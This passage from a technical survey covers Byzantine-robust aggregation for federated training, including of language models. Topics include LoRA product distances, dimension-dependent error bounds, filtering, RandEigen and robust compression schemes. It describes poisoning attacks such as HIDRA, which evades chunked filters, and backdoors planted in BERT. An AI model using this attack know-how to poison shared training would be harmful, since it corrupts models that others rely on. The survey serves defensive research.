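The hypergraph method outperformed the best older defence by 0.7 to 1.2 points. On AG News, it reduced both malicious clients' weights to almost zero while keeping all five honest clients. FoolsGold also suppressed the malicious clients but excluded an honest one for most of the training. Li, Cai and colleagues did not compare the same defence on factors and on products, so the results don't show whether inspecting products helped.

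### Comparing products without building them

Defences may look at factors because full products are large, but a server can compute the exact distance between two products without forming either one. The inner product of two updates, which is the sum of their entries multiplied pairwise, equals

$$\langle B_1A_1,\, B_2A_2\rangle = \operatorname{tr}\bigl[(B_1^\top B_2)(A_2A_1^\top)\bigr],$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both matrices in parentheses are only $r \times r$. The squared distance follows from three such numbers:

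$$\|B_1A_1-B_2A_2\|_F^2 = \langle B_1A_1,B_1A_1\rangle + \langle B_2A_2,B_2A_2\rangle - 2\langle B_1A_1,B_2A_2\rangle .$$

For the scalar clients with factors $(2, 0.5)$ and $(1.5, 2/3)$, the mixed term is $(2 \times 1.5)(2/3 \times 0.5) = 1$. The distance is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, which is correct because the two updates are the same.

At width 4096 and rank 8, an inner product takes about 524,000 multiplications, while forming one full product takes about 134 million. The server sums the results over all the weight matrices the clients adapt. It doesn't have to subtract the shared starting point $BA$, because this cancels in the distance between two clients' updates.

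Krum needs only these distances, so a server can run it exactly on the products. Krum picks one client's pair of factors, so the result has no cross terms and its rank doesn't need to be reduced. MultiKrum, nearest-neighbour mixing and the geometric median can also work from inner products. They return weighted averages of the updates, which the server can store as stacked factors. The server can't compute the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean from inner products, because both sort the clients' values for every entry of the full matrix.

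The server can also reduce the rank of a stacked average with little computation. Chen, Liu and Zhu's GLoRA finds a common set of axes for the clients' $B$ factors, expresses every update in those axes, and averages the updates. The result equals the exact average if the number of axes is at least the sum of the clients' ranks. With fewer axes, the server loses the directions that the clients share least. Aggregation took 8.3 seconds with the full number of axes and 2.2 seconds with a tenth of them, compared with 70.7 seconds for FlexLoRA. GLoRA does not defend against malicious clients, but a robust rule could choose the averaging weights before GLoRA combines the updates.

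Comparing products removes the false distances that rotations create, but it can't distinguish a harmful update whose product resembles the honest ones. The clients that trained on harmful answers in Ye and colleagues' experiments may have produced such updates. The server also can't compute the distances between products under ordinary secure aggregation.

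## Robust aggregation with millions or billions of parameters

For several common robust rules, the worst-case error grows with the number of trainable parameters, $d$, even when the server compares whole updates instead of LoRA factors. Statisticians have developed rules that avoid this growth, but the original versions were far too slow for neural networks, and a shortcut that made them usable also made them vulnerable to attack. How much the problem matters for language models depends on the number of clients as well as on $d$.

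### How small errors add up

The median and the trimmed mean handle each parameter separately. Suppose the honest clients' values for every parameter vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the Byzantine clients can shift the rule's result by 0.1 for each parameter. Each shift is well within the normal variation, but over $d$ parameters the shifts put the result at a Euclidean distance of $0.1\sqrt{d}$ from the honest mean. This distance is 1 for 100 parameters and 100 for a million. The honest updates still have a standard deviation of 1 in any direction, so with a million parameters the result is off by 100 standard deviations.

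Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, divide robust rules into two classes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of Byzantine clients and $\sigma$ the largest standard deviation of the honest updates in any single direction. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case distance from the honest mean is

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon d}\;\sigma \ \text{ for a weak rule}, \qquad \sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\sigma \ \text{ for a strong rule}.$$

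The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all protect large models poorly, because their worst-case error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of trained parameters. This factor is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters, about 4,500 for a LoRA adapter with 20 million, and about 89,000 for all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.

These factors come from a worst-case bound and don't estimate actual damage. To reach the bound, an attacker has to push nearly every coordinate as far as the rule allows. Choudhary and colleagues mention earlier findings that attacks on weak rules barely affected training when fewer than 1% of the updates were malicious.

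Neither the definition of $(f,\kappa)$-robustness from the background section nor the proven $\kappa$ for the trimmed mean contains $d$. The error bound can still grow with $d$ because it is proportional to the spread of the honest updates, which adds up their variance over all directions. If the updates vary equally in $d$ directions, the total is $d$ times the variance in any one of them. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) therefore assumes a limit only on the largest variance in a single direction, a weaker assumption than a limit on the total.

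The difference is especially large when clients add random noise to every coordinate to protect their data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) explains that this noise makes the total variance grow with $d$, while the largest variance in a single direction does not.

### Filtering along the direction of greatest variance

Strong aggregation rules use the fact that a minority of clients can't move the mean far without increasing the variance. To move the mean by a distance $\delta$, a share $\varepsilon$ of the clients must lie about $\delta/\varepsilon$ from the other clients' mean on average, which adds roughly $\delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance in that direction.

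Suppose honest clients' updates have a variance of 1 in every direction and 10% of the clients are Byzantine. To move the mean by 1, the Byzantine clients have to send updates about 10 away from the honest mean. This raises the variance in the direction of the shift to almost 10. No single coordinate needs to look unusual, because the shift can be spread across millions of them.

The standard strong rule, called filtering, works as follows:

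1. The server computes the mean of the updates and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, the server returns the mean.
3. Otherwise, it measures how far each update lies from the mean along that direction. It removes updates, or lowers their weight, according to this distance.
4. It repeats these steps with the remaining updates. It has to find a new direction each time, because the Byzantine clients may have spread their updates over several directions.

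The threshold is usually between 4.5 and 9 times the variance of honest updates. If it were much lower, the server would throw out many honest updates. To set the threshold, the server must estimate this variance, which is hard without some clients it already trusts.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) avoids the threshold with a rule called CAF. CAF repeatedly lowers the weights of outlying updates, records the largest variance after each step, and returns the mean from the step where that variance was lowest. The server only has to supply an upper limit on the number of Byzantine clients. The experiments used two small image datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

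The main problem with strong rules is the amount of computation they need. The direction of greatest variance is the main eigenvector of the $d \times d$ covariance matrix, and the standard exact method for finding it takes about $d^3$ operations. Choudhary and colleagues estimate 150 seconds on one processor core for $d=10{,}000$. With the same cubic scaling, one computation would take about 57 days for a network with 320,000 parameters, and filtering may need many per round. The matrix alone would fill about 410 GB at four bytes per entry.

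### Why splitting the updates brought the problem back

Practical versions of strong rules avoided this cost by splitting each update into chunks of, for example, 1,000 parameters, running the rule on each chunk separately, and joining the results. With fixed-size chunks, the cost grows only in proportion to $d$.

Choudhary and colleagues showed that this shortcut loses the main advantage of a strong rule. Even a strong rule allows a small error, on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ standard deviations. An attacker can cause that error in each of the $c$ chunks, and the errors combine as they do across single coordinates, for a total on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon c}$. Because $c$ is proportional to $d$, the total error again grows with $\sqrt{d}$. A network with 320,000 parameters has 320 chunks, which multiply the error by about 18. An 8-billion-parameter model would have 8 million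 chunks, which would multiply it by about 2,800.

Their attack, HIDRA, comes close to this bound. They tested it on image classifiers with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, against chunked versions of filtering and of another strong rule, No-Regret. In several tests, accuracy fell from over 80% to under 10%. On MNIST with filtering, it fell from 94% to 7%, and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell by 62 points. Earlier attacks had reduced accuracy by less than 5 points under the same conditions.

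The attackers in those tests could see every honest update. When they could see only their own clients' data, the loss was almost the same on MNIST, at 86 points, but only 26 points on CIFAR10. All clients had similar data, which should be the easiest case for a defence, so honest clients that looked like outliers can't explain the failure.

The damage was probably worse because the defences used one fixed threshold for all chunks, based on the chunk with the largest variance. In chunks where the honest updates agreed closely, this threshold was far higher than the attackers needed to avoid detection. Choudhary and colleagues point out that a separate threshold for each chunk would not solve the problem, because each would still have to be above the honest variance in its chunk.

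They also argue that the computational bottleneck is fundamental. For a certain class of inputs, one can compute the direction of greatest variance from a strong rule's output with very little extra work. A fast strong rule would therefore also be a fast way to find that direction, and they knew of no such method for large $d$ in general. But they acknowledge in a footnote that approximate methods need only about $n^2d$ operations, where $n$ is the number of updates. In their MNIST tests, $n^2d$ is 3.2 billion, about one ten-millionth of $d^3$.

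### RandEigen

Kolluri and Saxena also worked on a defense against their own attack. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) present RandEigen, which they describe as the first strong rule whose running time is nearly proportional to the total size of the updates. It changes filtering in two ways.

First, it shrinks the updates before looking for the main direction. The server multiplies every update by the same random matrix, which reduces its length from $d$ numbers to about $100 \ln d$. For BERT, a 2018 language model with roughly 134 million parameters, that is about 1,870 numbers. With high probability, this projection approximately preserves the sizes of the updates and the distances between them. The server finds the main direction in the smaller space, decides which clients to remove, and averages the original updates of the remaining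 clients. Because the server doesn't split the updates into chunks, an attacker doesn't get a separate error allowance in each chunk.

Second, RandEigen needs no preset threshold because it stops when the largest variance hardly changes from one step to the next, which suggests that no strong outliers are left. It also stops after $2n\varepsilon$ steps or when it has removed more than a fraction $5\varepsilon$ of the clients. The server still needs the value of $\varepsilon$, or at least a guess.

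RandEigen was about 15 times faster than filtering at 1,000 dimensions and more than 300 times faster at about 9,000. The table shows accuracy in percent with 20% malicious clients, except in the last row. In SST-2, the model labels film reviews as positive or negative.

| Test | Plain average | Chunked filtering | RandEigen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, HIDRA | 10.0 | 9.8 | 93.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HIDRA | 8.8 | 10.1 | 76.8 |
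| BERT on SST-2, HIDRA | 44.8 | 43.7 | 92.7 |
| BERT on SST-2, no attack | 94.5 | 92.9 | 92.5 |

With either of the other two methods, BERT did worse than guessing under the HIDRA attack. RandEigen kept it as accurate as it was without an attack. When all clients were honest, however, BERT was 2 points less accurate with RandEigen than with plain averaging. RandEigen also reduced the success rate of a backdoor in BERT from 100% to 6.6%. Lee and colleagues report that it countered ten attacks in total, including some on non-federated training.

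The HIDRA tests are less demanding than they appear, because HIDRA was built to exploit fixed thresholds, which RandEigen does not have. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly why their defence stops the attack. An attack designed against RandEigen would test its limits better.

The proof covers a smaller share of malicious clients than the experiments do. It assumes that at most 1/12 of the clients are Byzantine, or about 8%, while the main experiments go up to 20%. Lee and colleagues say that results stayed similar up to 33%. For the version without projection, the proof limits the expected error to

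$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+2\right)\sigma .$$

This bound does not depend on $d$, but it is large. It allows an error of 116 standard deviations at $\varepsilon = 1/12$ and 903 at $\varepsilon = 1/100$. Fewer attackers should do less harm, so the increase probably comes from a weakness in the proof rather than in the rule.

Lee and colleagues also caution that limiting the error in each round "does not imply a complete defense against all possible poisoning attacks". An attack might reach its goal without biasing any single round much. Training on harmful answers may be one such attack. Several classical defences failed to separate the updates it produced from honest ones.

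### Projection before aggregation

Random projection can also speed up older aggregation rules. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, project the updates into a lower-dimensional space and run a rule such as Krum or the geometric median there. The rule gives each client a weight, and the server uses these weights to average the original updates. The method only works with rules that compare whole updates by distance. It can't be used with the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, because the projection mixes the coordinates.

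The size of the small space depends on the number of clients $M$ and not on the size of the model. To preserve all squared lengths to within a fraction $\tau$, except with probability $p$, it is enough to have

$$k \ge \frac{18}{\tau^2}\left(M + 2\ln\frac{2}{p}\right)$$

dimensions. This is possible because $M$ updates span a space of at most $M$ dimensions, however many parameters each one has.

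In tests with 50 clients and $k=4096$, the projection cut the time for one Krum aggregation on CIFAR10 from about 8 seconds to 0.07 seconds. Accuracy was usually similar, but the Bulyan rule, for example, lost 5 to 7 points on TinyImageNet, a larger image dataset, with 30% malicious clients in the three attacks where training worked at all.

The speed-up raises the error bound by a factor of $(1+\tau)/(1-\tau)$. In the set-up used by Zuo and colleagues, with a 1% chance of failure in a given round, $\tau \approx 0.52$ and the factor is about 3.1, which is large for a speed-up they describe as almost free. The measured losses were mostly much smaller than this factor suggests, and a server can tighten the bound by choosing a larger $k$.

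The method speeds up weak rules but does not make them robust. Krum selects nearly the same updates in the small space as in the full one, so it keeps the same weaknesses. In the tests where the geometric median failed to converge under attack, it generally also failed with the projection. RandEigen uses a similar projection but combines it with a rule that searches for the direction of greatest variance.

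### With few clients, the cubic cost disappears

The cost of $d^3$ comes from building a matrix with $d$ rows and columns. A server with 20 clients doesn't need one. Let $X$ be the matrix whose 20 rows are the clients' updates after the server has subtracted their mean. The two matrices

$$\tfrac{1}{n}X^\top X \quad (d \times d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{n}XX^\top \quad (n \times n)$$

have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the largest variance can be read off the small one. Its main eigenvector also gives each client's position along the main direction, up to a common scale, which is all that filtering needs.

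Computing the small matrix takes about $n^2d$ multiplications. For 20 clients and a LoRA adapter with 20 million parameters, this is 8 billion, which a modern GPU can do in well under a second. For all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, it is 3.2 trillion, which is still little work compared with training. The result is exact, and the matrix is far smaller than the one RandEigen would use after projection, which would have about 1,700 rows for the adapter.

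The server can also process the parameters in blocks to save memory. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the inner products of their blocks, so the server can add up the 20 by 20 matrices of inner products from all the blocks and run the rule once on the total. In contrast, the defences that HIDRA broke ran the rule separately on each block.

This also works for LoRA. Filtering requires only the inner products between clients' matrices $BA$, which the server can compute from the thin factors, as the previous section showed. The server can therefore filter by the change each client makes to the model without building a full-size matrix.

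### With few clients, strong guarantees are less useful

The proof for RandEigen holds only when at most one twelfth of the clients are Byzantine. In a federation of 20 clients, it therefore covers one Byzantine client, and with fewer than 12 clients, it covers none. Many of the federated language model experiments described so far had ten clients, and some of these used only three per round.

At the same time, few clients make the weak rules look better. The differences among $n-f$ honest updates span at most $n-f-1$ directions, even if each update has billions of parameters. Their total variance is therefore at most $(n-f-1)\,\sigma^2$. Combined with the definition of $(f,\kappa)$-robustness, this gives

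$$\text{error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\kappa\,(n-f-1)}\;\sigma ,$$

which does not contain $d$. In effect, the number of clients replaces the number of parameters. The table uses the values of $\kappa$ from the background section and gives the largest possible error in multiples of $\sigma$. The figure for RandEigen is a limit on the expected error.

| Rule | 1 of 20 clients Byzantine | 4 of 20 clients Byzantine |
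| --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed mean | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Geometric median | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Krum | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| RandEigen | 188 | no guarantee |

For a federation of this size, each of the three weak rules has a better guarantee than the strong one, RandEigen. If 5% of the clients are Byzantine, the trimmed mean has a lower bound than RandEigen until about 105,000 clients take part in a round. This threshold depends on a loose constant in RandEigen's proof, and a tighter proof could make RandEigen's bound the lower one with far fewer clients. The comparison also doesn't predict which rule would do better under a real attack.

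The factor of 89,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model is therefore misleading for a federation of 20 clients if $\sigma$ describes the updates that the clients sent. It could still apply if $\sigma$ described a large population from which the clients were drawn, but then even the mean of a small sample of honest clients' updates would have a random error that grows with $\sqrt{d}$. The attackers' contribution would still matter, because random errors tend to cancel over many rounds, whereas attackers can push in the same direction every time.

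Strong aggregation rules could become more useful if federated training of language models expands to thousands of clients. Secure aggregation would make them harder to use, because the server needs the clients' updates, or at least their inner products, to filter them. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* proposes a compromise called bucketing, in which the server sees only the combined update of each small group of clients. However, one Byzantine client can corrupt its whole group. If 20 clients form five groups of four, a single attacker controls 20% of the combined updates, which is more than the proof for RandEigen allows.

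### What LoRA changes

LoRA reduces $d$, but the square root limits the benefit. The rank-8 adapter in the background section has 1/256 as many trainable parameters as the full matrix, but $\sqrt{d}$ falls only by a factor of 16. Some methods for clients with little memory reduce $d$ much further by aggregating in a handful of random directions. With few clients, the smaller $d$ mainly saves time and memory, because the number of clients already limits the error.

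### Tests on language models

No published experiment appears to have tested a strong aggregation rule on a language model with more than a billion parameters. In the BERT tests, Lee and colleagues used 20 clients and 20 training steps, citing limited computing resources.

The largest model in a published test of this kind seems to be Pythia with 410 million parameters. In that test, reported in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025), 30 clients fine-tuned the model and the server was the adversary. A few of the clients used watermarked text from another language model. The watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that someone with a secret key can detect, and these clients wanted to use it to prove later that the shared model had learned from their data. The server ran RandEigen to remove these clients' influence.

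On one dataset with two watermarking clients, plain averaging left a trace that would arise by chance with a probability of about $10^{-24}$. With RandEigen, this probability was 0.28, so the trace was no longer detectable. The filter barely affected model quality, raising loss by at most 0.34%.

This shows that a strong rule can pick out a small group of clients in a model of this size. But that group consisted of honest clients with unusual data, and the rule removed many others too. In tests with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, about half of the clients that RandEigen filtered out had no watermarked data.

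In another test, all the clients trained on text from a language model, and the watermark strength was set to zero, so nothing distinguished the two groups. RandEigen still removed clients, and 93% of them came from the non-watermark group, which is about the share that random removal would give if two of the 30 clients were in the watermark group. A server that uses such a filter as a defence should therefore expect to lose some honest clients in every round, even when nobody is attacking. The loss hardly mattered here, but it could matter more if the removed clients were the only ones with data on some task.

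The closest test on a larger model is by Ye and colleagues, who tried DnC, an older defence that also looks for a main direction, on Llama2-7B. It gave little protection against training on harmful answers. According to Lee and colleagues, DnC is not a strong rule because it fails to limit the error when attackers adapt to it. The test had only three clients in each round, so even a strong rule would have had no guarantee.

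In October 2026, Li and colleagues wrote that Byzantine resilience in federated language models "has not been specifically addressed". They overlooked earlier work on Llama2-7B and similar models, but their claim is nearly true of strong aggregation rules. Their hypergraph defence has no comparable worst-case bound, and they did not compare it with filtering or RandEigen. The amount of computation doesn't explain the omission, since filtering the LoRA updates of their seven clients would need only a 7 by 7 matrix.

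## Compressing updates while guarding against faulty clients

The robust rules described so far need every client's full update. Compressing updates, by sending fewer numbers or fewer bits, helps clients with slow connections. But compression adds noise, which can make similar updates from honest clients look different. Robust rules work best when honest updates are close together, so careless compression weakens the rules and can even stop training.

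### Ways to send less

In random sparsification, or RandK, a client sends only $k$ randomly chosen coordinates of its $d$-dimensional gradient. The server multiplies them by $d/k$ and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the gradient is $(3, 1, -2, 4)$ and the client sends one coordinate. If it picks the third, the server reconstructs $(0, 0, -8, 0)$. That is a poor copy, but the average over the four possible choices is exactly $(3, 1, -2, 4)$, so the errors tend to cancel over many rounds. With $\alpha = d/k$, the expected squared error of the reconstruction $\tilde g$ is

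$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde g-g\|^2=(\alpha-1)\,\|g\|^2 .$$

This is 3 times the squared length of the gradient if the client sends one coordinate in 4, and 99 times if it sends one in 100.

Top-k sparsification keeps the $k$ largest coordinates and doesn't rescale them. In the example, the server gets $(0, 0, 0, 4)$. The squared error is 14, compared with an average of 90 for the random choice. But the errors no longer cancel. If the gradient stays the same, the client sends only the 4 every round, and the server never receives the other coordinates.

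Error feedback corrects this by having the client store what it left out, here $(3, 1, -2, 0)$, and add it to the next gradient. If that gradient is the same, the sum is $(6, 2, -4, 4)$, so the client sends the 6. In a newer version called EF21, the client and the server both store an estimate of the client's gradient, and the client sends only the largest coordinates of the difference between the gradient and the estimate. If the gradient doesn't change, the estimate goes from $(0, 0, 0, 4)$ to $(3, 0, 0, 4)$ to $(3, 0, -2, 4)$, and is exact after four rounds.

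Quantization keeps every coordinate but uses fewer bits for each. One common method, QSGD, randomly rounds each coordinate to one of a few levels. The extreme case sends only each coordinate's sign, which takes one bit. Methods can combine quantization with sparsification, and some methods for weak clients send only a few scalars per round.

### Why compression weakens robust rules

Suppose two honest clients have the same gradient $g$, and each sends 1% of the coordinates, chosen by its own random mask. Each reconstruction has an expected squared error of $99\|g\|^2$. Because the errors are independent, the expected squared distance between the reconstructions is $198\|g\|^2$, even though the gradients are identical. If both clients use the same mask, the distance is zero.

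An $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule only has to keep its squared error within $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest updates. With 20 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, the lowest possible $\kappa$ is 1/3. If the 16 honest clients all have the gradient $g$ but compress it with separate masks, their expected spread is $99 \times 15/16 \approx 93$ times $\|g\|^2$. The permitted squared error is then about $31\|g\|^2$, so the result can be off by more than five times the length of $g$. Without compression, the spread would be zero and every robust rule would return exactly $g$.

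The problem goes beyond a loose bound, because a Byzantine client can defeat Krum by sending only zeros. The zero vector has an expected squared distance of $100\|g\|^2$ from each honest reconstruction, compared with $198\|g\|^2$ between two honest ones. Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours, so it typically picks the zeros and the model stops changing. The coordinate-wise median fails even without an attacker. On average, one client in 100 sends a given coordinate, so nearly all of the 20 values are zero, and so is the median.

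Defences that compare directions have the same problem. The cosine similarity between two honest clients' reconstructions is only about 0.01 in this example, compared with 1 for their actual gradients.

### Voting and norm filtering

One early remedy was signSGD with majority vote, from 2018. Clients send only the sign of each gradient coordinate, and the server follows the majority. A Byzantine client can't gain influence by sending huge values, because each client has one vote per coordinate. But Gupta and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires honest gradients to follow identical distributions with a single peak. If three honest clients have gradients of 1, 1 and −5 for some parameter, the average is −1, so the server should increase the parameter, but the majority vote decreases it.

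*Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback* (Ghosh, Maity and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method's guarantee also doesn't cover more capable attackers, who see a gradient before deciding how to distort it, and that sign-based training doesn't always converge.

In their own method, each client sends a compressed gradient, and the server discards the gradients with the largest norms and averages the rest. This handles attackers who can send anything, but the proof assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution.

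It also allows little compression when there are many attackers. If 10% of clients are Byzantine, the main result requires the compressed gradient to keep more than about 72% of the original's squared length. To guarantee this for any gradient, Top-k would have to send about 72% of the coordinates, which saves almost no communication because the client must also send their positions. Real gradients may be concentrated in fewer coordinates, in which case Top-k could send fewer. The condition also assumes that Byzantine clients compress their messages as instructed, and it is stricter without that assumption.

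### Compressing changes instead of gradients

Later methods make the compression itself less noisy. The server keeps an estimate of each client's gradient, and the client compresses only the change since the last round. As training converges, the changes shrink and so does the compression noise. The server applies the robust rule to the estimates, which are full vectors, so mostly empty messages no longer distort the result.

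BROADCAST (2021) and Byz-VR-MARINA (2023) both compress updates while guarding against faulty clients. However, Byz-VR-MARINA occasionally needs uncompressed gradients, and both methods' guarantees weaken as compression increases. Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues introduced two successors in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (2024).

The first, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, works with random sparsification. Each message contains the change in the client's gradient plus a correction for part of the error in the server's estimate, so old errors fade without any uncompressed rounds. Byz-EF21 combines EF21 with a robust rule, which lets clients use Top-k. Ghosh and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for error feedback with norm filtering, but only for clients whose data come from the same distribution. The proof for Byz-EF21 allows clients' data to differ but requires each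 client to compute the gradient over all its data in every round. Rammal and colleagues explain that Byzantine clients have less room to "hide in the noise" as the honest estimates get closer together.

*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for full gradients. Each client keeps its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, and sends changes in it, compressed with Top-k. Averaging smooths out the noise from small batches of data, which would otherwise help attackers hide.

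The table compares the error that may remain no matter how long training runs. It leaves out constant factors and assumes that honest clients' gradients never differ by more than a fixed amount $G$. The last column applies to random sparsification that keeps one coordinate in 100, or to Top-k at any sparsity level.

| Method | Compression | Gradients the client needs | Remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
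| BROADCAST | Unbiased | Stored gradients for its examples | $100\,\kappa G^2$ |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | Unbiased | Full in some rounds | At least $100\,\kappa G^2$ |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | Unbiased | Full in some rounds | $\kappa G^2$ |
| Byz-EF21 | Top-k | Full in every round | $(\kappa+\sqrt{\kappa})\,G^2$ |
| Compressed momentum filtering | Top-k | Any batch size | $\kappa G^2$ |

In principle, the newer methods can therefore compress heavily without losing final accuracy. The extra $\sqrt{\kappa}$ in the bound for Byz-EF21 matters most when there are few attackers. With one Byzantine client in 20 and the best possible aggregation rule, it makes the bound about five times as large.

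Liu and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten characters. Nine of the 20 clients were Byzantine, and clients sent only the largest tenth of the coordinates. With the geometric median and nearest-neighbour mixing, accuracy was 80.4% without an attack, about 78% under three attacks, and 70.8% under a fourth, ALIE, in which attackers stay close to the honest average. This is a good result with nearly half the clients malicious, but the researchers split the data evenly, so honest clients probably had similar data.

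A successor, Byz-DM21, averages the momentum a second time. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) shows that this roughly halves the variance when each new gradient has a small weight in the average.

### RoSDHB: one mask for everyone

Gupta and colleagues returned to plain random sparsification and had every client use the same mask. *FedREP* (2023) had already proposed a similar idea under the name consensus sparsification. In the newer method, RoSDHB, one round runs as follows:

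1. The server randomly picks $k$ coordinates and sends the current model and this mask to all clients.
2. Each client computes its gradient and sends the $k$ values.
3. The server scales the values by $d/k$ and sets the other coordinates to zero.
4. It updates a momentum vector for each client, $m_i \leftarrow \beta m_i + (1-\beta)\,\tilde g_i$.
5. It applies a robust rule to the momentum vectors and uses the result to update the model.

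The server and clients can generate the same mask from a shared random seed, so the server doesn't need to send the mask and clients don't need to send the positions of their values. For an adapter with 20 million parameters, each position would take 25 bits, compared with 16 bits for the value itself.

Sharing a mask increases the error of the averaged update. When 16 honest clients with the same gradient use separate 1-in-100 masks, their errors partly cancel, and the expected squared error of their average is about $6.2\|g\|^2$. With a shared mask, they all make the same error, so the expected squared error of the average is $99\|g\|^2$. Momentum reduces this error by averaging over rounds. With $\beta=0.9$ and an unchanging gradient, it falls to about $5.2\|g\|^2$.

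Momentum is also necessary because a shared mask prevents false disagreement only between identical gradients. If clients have different gradients, the mask removes most of the differences and multiplies the rest by 100, so the expected spread in a single round is 100 times the true spread. With $\beta=0.9$ and unchanging gradients, momentum lowers this to about 6 times the true spread.

The convergence theorem bounds the squared length of the average honest gradient, which is zero at a stationary point. The bound has two parts. One shrinks as the number of rounds grows but is proportional to $d/k$, so sending one coordinate in 100 may require up to 100 times as many rounds. The other remains however many rounds are run, and depends on the Byzantine clients and the differences between honest ones, but not on compression.

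The theorem requires $\kappa B^2 \le 1/7$, where $B$ is the part of the $(G,B)$ condition that allows disagreement to grow with the gradient. With 4 Byzantine clients among 20, $B^2$ can therefore be at most 0.43, while the theoretical limit allows any value below 3. The theorem's settings are also impractical. When updates are compressed to one coordinate in 100, the largest learning rate it allows is paired with momentum that averages over roughly 190,000 rounds. The experiments used 250 or 300 rounds and learning rates chosen by trial.

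RoSDHB uses less client memory than Byz-DASHA-PAGE. Each client stores two full-length vectors (the model and the current gradient) instead of four. By Gupta and colleagues' count, the server stores $2(n+1)$ such vectors for $n$ clients under either method.

The experiments compared the two methods on image classification, aggregating updates with the trimmed mean, with ten honest clients and up to nine Byzantine ones. The table shows accuracy in percent when the attackers sent vectors pointing opposite to the honest clients' average.

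| Test | RoSDHB | Byz-DASHA-PAGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, at most 1 in 10 coordinates sent | over 92.5 | about 88.5 |
| Handwritten digits, 1 in 10, highly skewed data | 93.7 | 71.9 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | over 70 | about 44 |

RoSDHB also needed fewer rounds to reach the same accuracy, by a factor of more than 4.5 on the digits and 2.3 on the photographs at the compression levels that Gupta and colleagues highlight. In one configuration on the digits, it sent 89% fewer coordinates to reach that accuracy.

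Some of this gap may exist because the baseline, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, wasn't working as expected. On the photographs, it needed fewer rounds when compression was stronger, the opposite of what its theory predicts. The methods also differ in their masks and their momentum, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared mask. Clients sent at least one coordinate in 20 for the digits and one in four for the photographs, which is mild compression by language model standards.

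### Attacks that build up on the server

When clients send changes that the server adds to a running estimate for each client, a Byzantine client can send a small, normal-looking change in the same direction every round. After 1,000 rounds, the server's estimate for that client could be 1,000 times as large as any single message. Checking individual messages therefore isn't enough, but a robust rule that compares the accumulated estimates can limit the damage.

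*Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Dong, 2026) describes a method that limits each client's influence on the shared model instead of using a robust aggregation rule. The server shrinks a client's stored vector whenever its length exceeds a set limit, so a client can't gain unlimited influence by sending repeated messages.

Dong's mask is shared and partly random. Clients report which blocks of coordinates have changed most, and the server selects 13 of 157 blocks using a trimmed mean of the reports. The server then adds three random blocks, because Byzantine clients could otherwise steer the selection and keep an honest client's changes from ever reaching the server.

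The tests used a simple digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, trained by ten honest clients and two Byzantine ones. In the Min-Max attack, the attackers shift their updates as far from the honest average as they can without being detectable by distance. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | No attack | Min-Max attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed mean, uncompressed | 89.4 | 81.1 |
| Geometric median, uncompressed | 88.9 | 84.9 |
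| Compressed momentum filtering | 89.7 | 81.4 |
| Dong's method, full upload | 88.7 | 86.0 |
| Dong's method, shared mask | 88.6 | 88.5 |

Compressed momentum filtering was about as accurate as the uncompressed trimmed mean, with or without the attack. Under attack, Dong's method was more accurate with compression than without it. This may be because the mask also restricts what attackers can send, but Dong cautions that the attacks may not be equally strong against every method.

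The shared mask beat separate Top-k masks by 1.2 points on the digits, with no clear difference on a second dataset of clothing images. Removing error feedback had a far larger effect, lowering accuracy on the digits under the Min-Max attack from 86.8% to 36.0% in a smaller set of runs. The comparison did not include RoSDHB.

### Fed-DPRoC: sending a shared sketch

Clients can also preserve agreement by multiplying their updates by the same random matrix $R$, which turns each update's $d$ numbers into a sketch of $k$ numbers. As with the projections in the previous section, distances between updates stay nearly the same. Unlike in that section, the server receives only the sketches and can't average the original updates, so it has to apply a robust rule to the sketches and expand the result to full length.

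Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar (2025), in *FED-DPROC*, call a compression method robust-compatible if this whole procedure still satisfies the definition of robustness. Their framework, Fed-DPRoC, also has clients add random noise for privacy. For sketches, they prove that the new robustness coefficient $\kappa'$ satisfies

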